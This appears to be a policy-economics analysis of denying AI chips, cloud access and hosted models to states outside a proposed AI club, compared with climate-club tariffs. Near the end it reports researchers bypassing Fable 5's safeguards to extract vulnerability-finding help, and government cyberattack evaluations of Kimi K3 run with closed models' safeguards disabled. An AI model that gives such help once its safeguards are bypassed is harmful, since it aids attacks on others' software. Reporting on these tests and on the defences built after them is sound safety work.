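A ban wipes out both the seller's profit and the buyers' gain from the trade, and the seller loses twice as much as the buyers. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that margin, a ban on $10 billion of sales would cost Nvidia about $7.5 billion and the buyers about $3.7 billion. The seller's side would lose somewhat more, because part of what Nvidia counts as cost is profit for its suppliers, many of them in countries the club would want as members.

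A modest export tax costs the sender far less than denial does. If the tax is t per chip, the combined income of the company and its government is ((a − c)² − t²)/4b. With t at a tenth of a − c, that income falls by only 1 percent, or $75 million in the example, because the government collects most of what the company loses. The buyers lose 19 percent of their surplus, or about $710 million. The tax hurts the buyers more than the sender until t reaches two-thirds of a − c. Denial is so expensive for the sender because of the last step, from a heavy tax to a complete ban.

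The sender gains nothing from even a small export tax here, because the company already charges foreign buyers the most profitable price. If many exporters competed, a small tax could raise their price and benefit their country, much as a small tariff benefits an importing country.

The two-to-one ratio also depends on demand being a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1 percent rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage, whatever the starting price, so that a few buyers would pay very high prices for their first chips. A monopolist with a 75 percent margin then earns $7.5 billion on $10 billion of sales, but the buyers' surplus is $30 billion, so a ban costs the buyers four times as much as it costs the seller. The straight line is a useful starting point, but it isn't enough to show that a ban on AI chips would hurt the sender more than the target.

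### When the target loses more than the sender

Even with straight-line demand, a ban can hurt the target more than the sender if chips are worth more to the target's government than to the companies that buy them. A company bases what it will pay on the profit it expects, but its government may also care about tax revenue, military uses or benefits to other local businesses. If each chip brings the state an extra benefit of more than (a − c)/4, the target loses more than the sender. At Nvidia's margin, that threshold is about 37 percent of the chip's price. A government that thinks AI will determine its economic or military future could easily value the extra benefit above that.

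A shortage also reverses the result, by reducing what the sender loses. If Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it can sell the chips it denies an outsider to another customer. If that customer pays the same price, Nvidia loses nothing from the ban. With straight-line demand, Nvidia could discount those chips by up to about 37 percent without losing more than the outsider.

Denying chip exports may also benefit the club's own AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that American AI companies compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, so exports can leave them with too few to train frontier models. In a shortage, then, the club can gain something from denying exports, much as it can from a small tariff.

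### Are chips short in late 2026?

New Nvidia chips are in short supply. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that, based on the company's own comments, supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand the following year. In November, Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. According to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*, finance chief Colette Kress told analysts that demand still exceeded supply and that the company was trying to get more silicon wafers, substrates and advanced packaging. New orders for the B300, one of Nvidia's leading data centre chips, take 26 to 40 weeks, according to Taiwanese press accounts cited in eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*.

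Nvidia's forecasts are consistent with a shortage, though the company has an interest in overstating demand. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing products to China. Nvidia has lost most of a very large market and still sells what it can make.

Rented computing is less scarce. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. One executive said rents on multi-year contracts for some advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, a Taiwanese account of that report. At a trading event for computing contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

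Other measures show a smaller fall. On-demand rents for Nvidia's B200 fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, according to the same account. In early December, three companies that track rental prices still described them as relatively stable, according to *周末鬼故事多一則*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Rents had also risen a great deal beforehand. In India they rose 20 to 70 percent in a year, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

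Denial created part of the surplus. After the United States announced its November rule on cloud access, Asian data centres that had expected Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent for a B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though it was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

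This is the closest thing to a test of the shortage argument, and the result is fairly favourable to denial. The data centres could look for other customers in a market where rents had fallen only slightly. Their new customers would gain much of what the data centres lose, through cheaper computing, so a club containing both would lose even less. But rents had already started falling in October, before the announcement, and a 7 percent fall within weeks does not show what would happen if a club shut out many more customers for years.

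In a shortage, an outsider whose orders are filled last also loses fewer chips to an export ban, though each chip is more valuable. Chinese companies had ordered about six million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips, worth about $70 billion, but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. A ban would have denied them only those tens of thousands over that period.

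In the longer run, Nvidia can expand production, and each customer it has to refuse will then be a lost sale again. By the end of October it had committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. If a club closed a large market after Nvidia had placed those orders, the company might have to pay for components for more chips than it could sell. Denying exports therefore costs the sender little in late 2026, at least for new chips, but a club cannot count on this for the life of an agreement.

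### How the two penalties work in practice

| | Tariff | Denial of AI inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Applies to everything the outsider sells to the club | Applies to a few things the outsider buys |
| Grading | Members can set any rate | Members can set quotas or limits on chip performance, or refuse all sales |
| Revenue | Members collect duties | Members collect nothing |
| Speed | Costs begin with the next shipment | Hosted models stop the same day, but computing capacity shrinks slowly |
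| Existing stocks | Offer the outsider little protection | Let the outsider keep computing |
| Administration | Customs officers check goods arriving at home | Licensing officials assess buyers and uses abroad |

Nordhaus compared what a general tariff would cost each of his 15 regions with the damage it would do to the others by staying out. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, the damage totaled $124 billion a year across all regions. A 2 percent tariff would cost them $102 billion, treating each region as the only one outside. The two amounts did not match region by region, but they were close enough for him to call the tariff reasonably well targeted.

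Denying exports only sometimes penalizes a state in proportion to the danger it poses. A government that plans to import chips for a huge training cluster would lose a lot, while one with no such plans would lose little and probably poses little danger. But a state that makes its own advanced chips could do as much damage as the first government and lose almost nothing.

A club could use quotas to vary how much it denies outsiders, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, or it could charge them more for chips. The calculation above suggests that charging more would cost the sender much less than a ban. But the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Washington could not simply add a surcharge to Nvidia's foreign sales. A rich outsider could also keep buying at the higher price, which defeats the purpose if the club wants to stop dangerous development as well as persuade states to join.

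If a country replaces a quarter of its chips each year, a complete ban still leaves it with three-quarters of its computing capacity after one year and half after two. It can delay the effect further by buying extra chips before a ban, although waits of up to 40 weeks make this difficult in late 2026. Exporters can also rush goods out before a tariff starts, but they pay it on everything they ship afterwards.

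An outsider that rents chips builds up no stock of its own. AI Frontiers proposes that the United States rent out chips in data centres at home or in closely allied countries instead of selling them, which would give providers a continuing income. Renting would also let members of a club adjust the penalty more finely, since they could limit an outsider's hours of use or charge it more.

The administrative difference is probably the hardest to remove. A customs officer levying a tariff has to establish where a shipment comes from, and the government earns money when the officer gets it right. A licensing official has to predict what a foreign buyer will do with a chip over several years, often with help from an exporter that would profit from the sale.

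### What trade law allows

Both penalties conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governs trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article I requires each member to give every other member's goods the best treatment it gives any country's goods. Article II requires each member to keep its tariffs within the ceilings it has listed. A tariff only on states outside a club breaks Article I, and it also breaks Article II wherever it raises the duty on a good above the ceiling.

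Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to allow his tariff rather than fitting it into an existing exception, which he thinks would make its legitimacy and durability doubtful. Requiring amendments would also show that climate change is an especially grave threat and that governments should not use such tariffs for every good cause. Supporters of an AI club would have to argue that their cause is equally grave.

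Those amendments would be difficult to get because, under the WTO's founding agreement, a change to Article I or II takes effect only when every member accepts it. A member that intended to stay out of the club could therefore block an amendment allowing the tariff meant to make it join. Three-quarters of the members can instead grant a temporary waiver in exceptional circumstances.

Article XI of the GATT prohibits bans and quotas on exports, including those imposed through licences, but it permits export taxes, even one high enough to cut sales as much as a ban would. A club could not get around Article XI by taxing only exports to outsiders, because Article I, which bars discrimination among WTO members, also covers export taxes.

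Export denial is easier to defend than a climate tariff under Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception. The article lets a WTO member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances that include war, other emergencies in international relations, and trade in goods that supply a military. The United States maintains that each government may judge for itself when the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, holding that panels can examine whether an emergency exists and whether the government is acting in good faith.

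A government could invoke Article XXI for a tariff as well, but it is easier to argue that advanced chips threaten security than that shoes or furniture do. The argument weakens if the club offers the same chips to any state that signs, because members would have to explain why signing makes the sale safe. They could do that if signing brought inspectors into the buyer's data centres, but they would struggle to if the only condition were leaving a rival organisation.

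Cloud computing and hosted models generally count as services, which fall under a separate WTO agreement from goods. That agreement has its own equal-treatment rule and a security exception worded nearly the same as the one for goods, but members promise to open their markets only in the sectors they list.

Neither agreement contains anything like Nordhaus's ban on retaliation. An outsider that loses access to chips can invoke the security exception to justify its own export ban. Article XXI specifically covers the materials from which fissionable materials are derived, which would include Kazakhstan's uranium.

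## How much does a state lose when it is shut out?

The 4 percent tariff in Nordhaus's worked example would cost the United States only about 0.1 percent of its 2011 output, but that was enough to make joining the climate club worthwhile. An AI club would need a similar estimate of what each outsider would lose in a year without chips, cloud computing or frontier models.

Trade economists have a simple formula for how much a country loses if it is cut off from all imports. It works reasonably well for a country's trade as a whole, but it can be badly wrong for a single input that buyers cannot easily replace.

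### Losing all imports

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many trade models, despite their different accounts of why countries trade, agree on how much a country would lose if it stopped. The answer depends on only two numbers:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods, and ε is the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch away from imports when these become more expensive. With an elasticity of 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 percent relative to domestic purchases. (Arkolakis and colleagues write the elasticity as a negative number, so their exponent has a minus sign.)

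In 2000, 93 percent of American spending went to domestic goods, and most estimates put the elasticity between 5 and 10. By the formula, losing all foreign trade would have cut American real income by 0.7 to 1.4 percent. A country that spent 20 percent on imports would lose 4.4 percent at an elasticity of 5.

Suppose a country spends 1 percent of its budget on imported AI inputs and makes everything else at home. At an elasticity of 5, losing those inputs would cost it 0.2 percent of its income. But that elasticity is an average over all kinds of goods, many of which have close domestic substitutes, and most countries make nothing comparable to an Nvidia chip. If the elasticity for AI inputs were 0.5, the loss would be 2 percent.

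At still lower values the formula breaks down. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.6 between domestic and imported AI-intensive products, a category that includes computers, telecommunications and finance. In the simplest model that Arkolakis and colleagues use, the trade elasticity equals the elasticity of substitution minus one, so here it would be negative. A country that lost all its imports would then have no income, because no amount of other goods could make up for the missing ones. That is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how heavily the estimated loss depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI chips.

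### Why an input can cost more than its price

Companies use chips to produce other things, so a chip shortage also affects the industries that buy from those companies. In *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimated this effect for trade in general. In a model without intermediate goods, the United States gains 4.5 percent from trade. The gain rose to 9 percent when they added industries that buy from one another, and to 13 percent when they also made inputs realistically hard to replace. For Mexico, which trades more, the three figures are 11, 16 and 44.5 percent. The 4.5 percent starting figure for the United States is well above that of Arkolakis and colleagues, so the increases are more informative than the levels.

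Hulten's theorem is a rule of thumb for estimating the loss from a small disruption. It multiplies the input's sales, as a share of national output, by the size of the disruption. If an input accounts for 1 percent of output and becomes 10 percent less productive, output falls by about 0.1 percent. The rule becomes less accurate as the disruption grows. When a hard-to-replace input becomes scarce, its price rises so much that its share of the economy grows, and each further reduction does more damage than the last.

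Oil in the 1970s is the standard example. Baqaee and Farhi's 2017 draft of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* estimated that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.7 percent under the simple rule, but by 2.4 percent with this effect included. In the version published in 2019, including the effect almost triples the estimate.

Germany's dependence on Russian energy led to an argument over the same question. In March 2022, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues) estimated that a complete stop to energy imports from Russia would reduce German output by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run. The version published in 2024 calls the effects "substantial but manageable", because companies could replace some of the energy and buy some energy-intensive products elsewhere. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, objected that these estimates were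 strongly biased towards small losses, especially a version of the calculation that gave only 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

Economists disagreed by a factor of ten or more about how much Germany would lose without a fuel it had imported for decades. Estimates for compute are unlikely to be more precise, since most of its uses are only a few years old.

### A worked example for compute

A rough calculation can still show which numbers matter. Suppose that output depends on compute and on everything else, such as labour, buildings and other machines. Let A be compute's share in output, meaning the part of national income that pays for it, and let k be the fraction of its compute that a country keeps after a denial, relative to what it would otherwise have had. In the standard production function that economists call Cobb-Douglas, output falls by

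1 − k^A

If the country keeps a fifth of its compute (k = 0.2), it loses 1.6 percent of its output when A is 1 percent and 7.7 percent when A is 5 percent. The values of k and A are illustrative.

Lost output overstates the harm, because a country that cannot buy compute keeps the money it would have spent. If it would have imported all its compute at a price equal to the value of the last unit, it saves A(1 − k) of output. When A is 1 percent, the saving is 0.8 percent of output and the net loss is 0.8 percent. When A is 5 percent, the saving is 4 percent and the net loss is 3.7 percent. Even the smaller loss is about eight times the 0.1 percent that the climate tariff costs the United States. On these assumptions, denial would do as much harm as the tariff if compute accounted for about 0.12 percent of output.

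The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that other inputs can replace compute to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The next table shows the same country's losses, in percent of output, at two other elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost, A = 1% | Net loss, A = 1% | Output lost, A = 5% | Net loss, A = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 1.1 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
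| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 12.7 |

When A is 1 percent, the net loss is ten times as large in the bottom row as in the top one. At an elasticity of 0.5, as compute becomes scarce, its share of output rises from 1 percent to almost 5 percent, as in Baqaee and Farhi's account of oil.

For 2026, the lower losses seem more realistic. Only a few years ago, people did most of the work that AI now does, and in a country without AI they could do it again, more slowly and at greater cost. A state cannot lose more than AI would have added to its economy. A sudden loss of gas or oil is different, because companies have built factories that cannot run on anything else. This difference will become less reassuring as companies redesign their work around AI and stop employing people who could take over from it.

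Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of A. At the rate of the quarter ending in October 2026, they come to about $460 billion a year, or around 0.4 percent of world output of roughly $120 trillion. Buyers also pay for other companies' chips, buildings and electricity, and much of the spending is in the United States. An A of 1 percent is therefore plausible for a country that uses AI heavily, while 5 percent describes an economy in which AI does a much larger share of the work.

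A is larger in countries that specialise in software, finance or research, and smaller where most people farm or do manual work. It grows as AI takes over more tasks. Cheaper chips and more efficient models could raise or lower A, since people may respond to lower prices by using much more AI. Spending on compute may understate A if part of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, such as workers who learn new skills or companies that copy a successful product.

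The value of k also matters, and it depends on the chips a country already owns, the chips it can make itself, and how much smuggled or rented compute it can get. If the country has a large stock of chips, k starts close to 1 and falls as they wear out, until domestic production begins to replace them.

### What published estimates find

Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF provide the closest published estimate of how much a state would lose from restricted access. They divided the world into regions and estimated how much AI would raise productivity in each over ten years. The gain depends on how many jobs involve tasks that AI can affect, how well prepared the region is to use AI, and whether it has access to the technology. They then put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which adds the effects on investment, trade and prices.

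With unrestricted access and rapid productivity growth, output after ten years is 5.4 percent higher in the United States than it would be without AI. The gain is 3.5 percent in China, 3.0 to 3.2 percent in the two groups of other emerging markets, and 2.7 percent in low-income countries.

In a second scenario, geopolitical tension and export restrictions leave low-income countries and emerging markets other than China short of advanced processors and other AI technology. Their access falls to half its normal value, which halves their productivity gain from AI. After ten years, their output is about 1 percentage point lower than it would be with full access, while output in rich countries and China is almost unchanged. The affected countries lose only about a third of their output gain, despite losing half of the productivity gain, probably because they still benefit from trade with countries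 that use AI freely.

A country with an output of $1 trillion would lose about $10 billion a year by the end of the decade. That is the same order of magnitude as the losses in the worked example, but it is weak confirmation because Cerutti and colleagues assumed that productivity gains would be halved, rather than estimating the effect from an actual shortage of chips. Their scenario also covers more than an AI club could withhold, including data and other infrastructure. A complete cutoff could do more damage, and a leaky one would do less.

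The loss also depends on how much AI raises productivity. Cerutti and colleagues cite two estimates of the gain in the United States over ten years, 0.7 percent by the economist Daron Acemoglu and 6.8 percent by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The two estimates use the same framework but different assumptions about how many tasks companies can profitably automate. The IMF scenario with restricted access uses a fairly high productivity estimate. The paper's low estimate gives output gains about a third as large, so the loss from restricted access would probably fall too, to about 0.3 percentage points. These figures rest on evidence from 2024 and earlier, and would tend to be too low for more capable systems.

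The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) projects that AI could raise world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040, according to the WTO press release carried in DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence could transform world trade with right policies, report*. The scenarios behind this range differ in how far poorer countries catch up in policy and technology, not in whether one country's supplies are cut off. If the projection is right, a typical country that gained nothing from AI would be roughly 11 percent poorer in 2040 than with full access. This suggests an upper limit on the loss, since a country outside the agreement would still have older chips, open-weight models and some trade with countries that use AI.

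Denying access would hurt most in countries that are ready to use AI. In the IMF study, about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. Low-income countries score 0.35 on the IMF's index of AI preparedness, less than half the American score of 0.77. Emerging markets therefore lose more than low-income countries in the scenario with restricted access.

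*AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, argues that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI brings most of its gains, and that many also lack digital infrastructure, skilled workers and finance. More chips would do little for a country that cannot power or staff a data centre. The threat of being shut out is therefore weak against the poorest states, although they would probably give up almost nothing by meeting most of the agreement's obligations.

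### What China shows about a shortage

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, which makes China the best-observed case of a large economy being denied chips. Its loss could be measured by comparing the compute it has with the compute it would have bought without controls. Nobody can observe what it would have bought, but orders give some idea. Chinese orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, worth about $70 billion, equal roughly 0.35 percent of the country's annual output. They may be inflated, since buyers often order more than they need when they expect to receive only part of it.

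Chinese companies also work hard to get compute abroad. Rented access to foreign data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

Suppose China lost that quarter and A is 1 percent. Its output would fall by almost 0.3 percent, but its net loss would depend on how short of compute it already was. With no earlier restrictions, it would save nearly as much on rent as it lost in output, for a net loss of about 0.04 percent, or $7 billion a year in an economy of about $20 trillion. If earlier controls had already reduced its compute to a fifth of what it wanted, the same cut would save it much less rent, and the net loss would be about 0.23 percent, or $46 billion a year. A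 country short of chips uses what compute it has left for its most valuable work, so taking away cloud access after chips does more harm than either measure would alone.

A country can train a few excellent models and still lack the capacity to run them for hundreds of millions of users. When the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, many people saw it as a major step towards closing the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the quality of a country's best model is a poor measure of how much its factories, hospitals and banks could have gained from cheaper compute.

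The models' success may also depend heavily on banned chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If he is right, the controls leaked, and the companies' success does not show what they could have done without the chips.

DeepSeek may soon provide better evidence. Singh reports that it plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, in a project due in 2027. Most other large Chinese technology companies still train their main models using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If they lost access to Nvidia chips, they would also have to rewrite code and retrain engineers, which would add costs that the chips' price doesn't include.

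### Which input matters most?

| What the club withholds | What the outsider loses | What it can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | New computing capacity and replacements for old chips | Its existing stock, domestic chips and rented compute |
| Cloud access | Capacity in other countries' data centres | Its own data centres, if it has any |
| Hosted frontier models | The difference between the best model and the best one it can run itself | Open-weight models |

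Losing access to chips probably hurts a country most over several years, because chips determine how much AI of any kind it can run. Without them, it can download the best open-weight model and still be unable to serve more than a few users. Chips also let a country train models for its own language or laws and keep using those models whatever happens to its relations with the club.

Cloud access makes up a quarter of China's compute, but in a country with no large data centres it could be almost everything.

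Losing hosted models looks less serious for most businesses, at least while good open-weight models are available. According to Singh, many American businesses, particularly small and medium-sized ones, use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. These companies could buy access to the strongest American models but don't, so a foreign company doing similar work would lose little if it were denied access. The loss would be larger in research, advanced programming or cyber defence, where a small difference in ability can decide whether a model completes the task.

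This holds only if the outsider has somewhere to run an open-weight model. A customer that pays for a hosted model is also paying for the chips that run it, so if the club withholds both hosted models and cloud access from a country with few chips, the country loses nearly all its AI. Adding up separate estimates for the three inputs would give the wrong total. Losing hosted American models adds little to the penalty for China, which has its own models and many of its own chips, but losing models and cloud access may be the whole penalty for a country that has neither.

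### Military and intelligence losses

A government may care more about how denial affects its armed forces and intelligence services than about losing a percentage point of output. An army with worse AI may take longer to find targets, plan supplies or detect an attack on its networks, and an intelligence service may miss an important message because it cannot read millions of them in time.

These losses are hard to express in money. A slightly better chance of winning a war has no market price. The value of military AI also depends on what a rival has. If two neighbours both lose half their compute, neither may be any less safe, but a much smaller loss to only one of them could matter a great deal. Much of the relevant information is secret, and the worst losses would occur only in a crisis that may never come.

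An average estimate of the loss would help little, because the loss depends on how much AI reduces a country's risk of war. If a war would cost a country a full year's output, and better AI reduces the chance of that war by 1 percentage point a year, then losing the AI means an expected loss of 1 percent of output annually. If the reduction is only a tenth of a point, the loss is a tenth as large. With no record of past AI wars, officials can't tell which figure is right, so governments could reasonably value the same chips very differently.

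A shortage may also affect the military less than civilians. A government that keeps a fifth of its compute can give its armed forces first claim on it, and they may need little compared with businesses and households. Civilians would then bear most of the loss, and the military would suffer mainly where it needs the newest chips or a frontier model that it cannot run at home. This weakens the argument that denying chips would deprive a hostile army of useful AI, at least in a country that already has a reasonable stock of chips.

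Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns governments about another strategic risk, relying on AI that a foreign country can withdraw. It cites Elon Musk's ability to influence the fighting in Ukraine by turning coverage from his satellite internet service, Starlink, on and off. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral AI to develop models that keep military intelligence on French servers. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, though American cloud companies still operate key facilities.

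Canada has committed less than 0.1 percent of one year's output. The government would pay at least that much to reduce this risk, but the figure is little guide to what it would pay to avoid losing access in a war. Not all of this concern adds to P. A state that joins an AI club to get American chips and models gives Washington another way to pressure it later, which its defence ministry may count as part of C, the cost of joining. The more a government fears losing foreign AI in a crisis, the more it may want guarantees of supply, or an independent programme, before it agrees to depend on the club.

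## How long before outsiders replace what they are denied?

Denying an outsider chips, cloud services or models gives it a reason to make them itself or find another supplier. Each substitute lowers the penalty, P, for the rest of the agreement's life, whereas a tariff can last as long as the trade it taxes. Two penalties that are equal in their first year can therefore differ greatly in total.

### What a shrinking penalty is worth

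Suppose a denial costs an outsider P in the first year, and the loss then shrinks at a rate d as substitutes arrive. The outsider's government discounts future losses at a rate r. Today's value of the loss t years from now is P × e^(−(r+d)t), and adding up all future years gives

P / (r + d)

If r is 5 percent and d is 20 percent, the total is 4P. A tariff that costs P every year forever has a d of zero, so its total is 20P. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured d for AI inputs.

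The obligations of membership stay the same as the penalty shrinks. If they cost a state C every year, their total is C/r, or 20C. Ignoring G, the other gains from joining, a state that must commit permanently will join only if P is at least C(r + d)/r.

| Rate at which the loss shrinks (d) | Time until the loss halves | Total loss when r is 5 percent | First-year loss needed to outweigh C |
|---|---|---|---|
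| 0 | Never | 20P | C |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 10P | 2C |
| 20 percent | 3.5 years | 4P | 5C |
| 50 percent | 17 months | 1.8P | 11C |

A state is easier to persuade to join if it can leave later. If the loss from staying out is 2C in the first year and shrinks by 20 percent a year, joining permanently isn't worthwhile, but joining for the first three and a half years is. Joining may also slow the decline in that loss, because a member that can buy chips has less reason to pay for its own chip industry. A club therefore does better if outsiders join before they have spent money on building one.

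The total loss is lower for a country that already owns all the computing capacity it wants, because substitutes begin to arrive before its shortage becomes severe. If a quarter of its chips wear out each year and its loss is proportional to the capacity it lacks, the existing stock reduces the total from 4P to about 2P.

Other assumptions favour denial. A government that cares mainly about the next few years might discount at 25 percent, which makes the denial worth 2.2P and the tariff 4P, a much smaller difference. Whatever the outsider still lacks also becomes more valuable as AI does. If that value grows by 15 percent a year, the denial is worth P/(0.05 + 0.20 − 0.15), or 10P. P shrinks only if the outsider's substitutes improve faster than its need for them grows.

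### Chips take years to replace

China is the outsider with the best chance of replacing American chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints fine circuits with older machines and repeated exposures, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

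Huawei does not publish its output, and estimates conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts put the number several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled processors made by TSMC. In late 2026, Chinese companies had six million chips of a single Nvidia model on order, far more than either estimate, although those chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best.

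The roadmap Huawei announced in September 2025 suggests how far its chips lag behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 would perform one quadrillion operations a second at 8-bit precision in 2026, the 960 two quadrillion in late 2027, and the 970 four quadrillion in late 2028. Nvidia's B200, which was widely available in 2025, performs about 4.5 quadrillion. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, its best chip at the end of 2028 will still be slightly slower than one Nvidia's customers had three years earlier. Nvidia also now sells a newer generation, Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

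Comparing single chips overstates China's disadvantage, because Huawei can link thousands of weaker ones into a large system. This uses more electricity, which China has plenty of, but also more of the processors and memory that it struggles to make. For China, d is therefore probably low while the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold. Most other outsiders have no chip industry to expand and would have to wait until China has chips to spare. If China ever has enough to supply them, P could fall for all of them at about the same time.

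Cloud access is no easier to replace, since a data centre outside the club needs chips too. An outsider can switch quickly only if a provider beyond the club's control already has spare capacity.

### Models are replaceable within months

A customer denied access to hosted models can switch to an open-weight model the same day if it has somewhere to run one. Its remaining loss then depends on how far open-weight models trail hosted ones, and for how long.

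Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on this index. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so open-weight models had roughly kept pace but were not closing the gap.

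The lag in months depends on how one converts the points. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimates a lag of eight months, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimates six to nine. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

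The gap between open-weight and closed models is more serious in cyberattack and defence. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. But K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe kind of exploit, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

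In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary paying customer would not get that level of help. A trusted defender with special access might, and K3's lag could matter a great deal to that user.

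Even a small gap can be costly if it never closes. Suppose the best hosted models are worth $10 billion a year to a country, and open-weight models would give it $9 billion of that. Denial then costs it $1 billion a year. If the lag is permanent, the total is $20 billion in present value at a discount rate of 5 percent. A chip ban that costs $5 billion in its first year and 20 percent less each year after that costs the same in total.

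An outsider also needs enough chips to run the substitute. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips even if compressed to half a byte each. That is slightly more than the 16 chips that would trigger monitoring under the MIRI agreement. Chip controls may also slow the training of future substitutes, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

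### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States denied foreigners access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

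On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models were unaffected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

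The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass posed no special danger, because less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order withheld a capability that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

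On June 26, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

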